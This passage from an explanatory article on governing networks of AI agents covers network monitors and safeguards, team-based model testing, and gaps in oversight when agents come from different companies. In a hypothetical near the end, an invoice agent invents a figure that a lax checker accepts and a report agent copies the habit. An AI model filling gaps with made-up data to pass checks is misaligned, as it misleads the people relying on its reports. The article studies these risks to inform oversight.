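Tomašev and colleagues would still require developers to make each agent safe, but would add safeguards for the whole network. Network rules would limit what agents can reach and link each agent to a legal owner. Monitors would watch for unusual patterns and could pause activity, and outside regulators would set standards and assign liability.

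No single safeguard is likely to be enough. If four safeguards each missed 10% of problems independently, only one problem in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if they relied on the same model to spot problems, they could all miss the same ones. People can check some actions, but a large network of models could produce far more than they have time to read.

### Testing a model inside a team

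Defenders of single-model tests can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a developer can put a new model into the strongest team available, with the best harness and orchestrator, and measure what the team can do. If the team reaches a dangerous level, the developer can treat the model as dangerous even if one copy of it is not.

Vaid's results suggest that testers can study some group behaviour with even fewer resources. Many of the experiments gave one live agent a file of earlier submissions instead of running a team. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see other agents' graded work. Such a test would have shown a difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-luna, which looked much more alike when each worked alone.

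A single model is also the easiest thing to regulate. It has a known developer, who knows roughly how much computing the training used and can delay the release. A group of agents may exist only for an afternoon and have no owner, so lawmakers writing a rule for groups would have to decide who must test them and when. Testing the model in a team lets the law hold one company responsible while taking account of what groups can do.

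But the strongest team available at release may not be the strongest a year later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network more capable, and the model's developer might have no part in building that orchestrator. Team test results would therefore need an expiry date, or a rule requiring a new test after a major improvement in harnesses or orchestrators.

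### When the agents come from different companies

A developer can easily test a team made of its own models. But suppose the company in the earlier example uses one developer's agent to read invoices, a second developer's to write the quarterly report and a third's to check it. The checker accepts any table with no empty cells. The invoice agent fills a gap with last year's figure, and the checker accepts it. The report agent reads the accepted entry and starts filling gaps the same way.

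Each developer may have tested its agent thoroughly. The report agent never invented a figure in a team of its own copies, because none of them did it first. The invoice agent did so very rarely, and its copies didn't imitate it. The problem appears only when an agent that occasionally invents figures works with one that readily copies this behaviour. Vaid's large networks all ran on one model, so they don't show how often this would happen in mixed groups.

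Abilities could combine in the same way, because one company's model might have knowledge that another's lacks. If five developers each offer four models, there are 1,024 ways to choose one from each, even with the same tools and orchestrator. No developer could test every combination, and none has access to its competitors' unreleased models.

Oversight is easier when one company builds the whole system. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the EU's 2026 amendments give the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for AI systems whose model and software come from the same provider or group. This arrangement doesn't cover an agent that one company builds on another's model, and a task that passes through five companies' agents may have no obvious supervisor.

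An outside evaluator could fill part of the gap by testing agents from several companies together. It would need platforms to report which combinations people use, and developers to report when they change a model. Even then, each developer would see only its own agent's side of a conversation. When agents interact without a shared platform, there may be no complete record.
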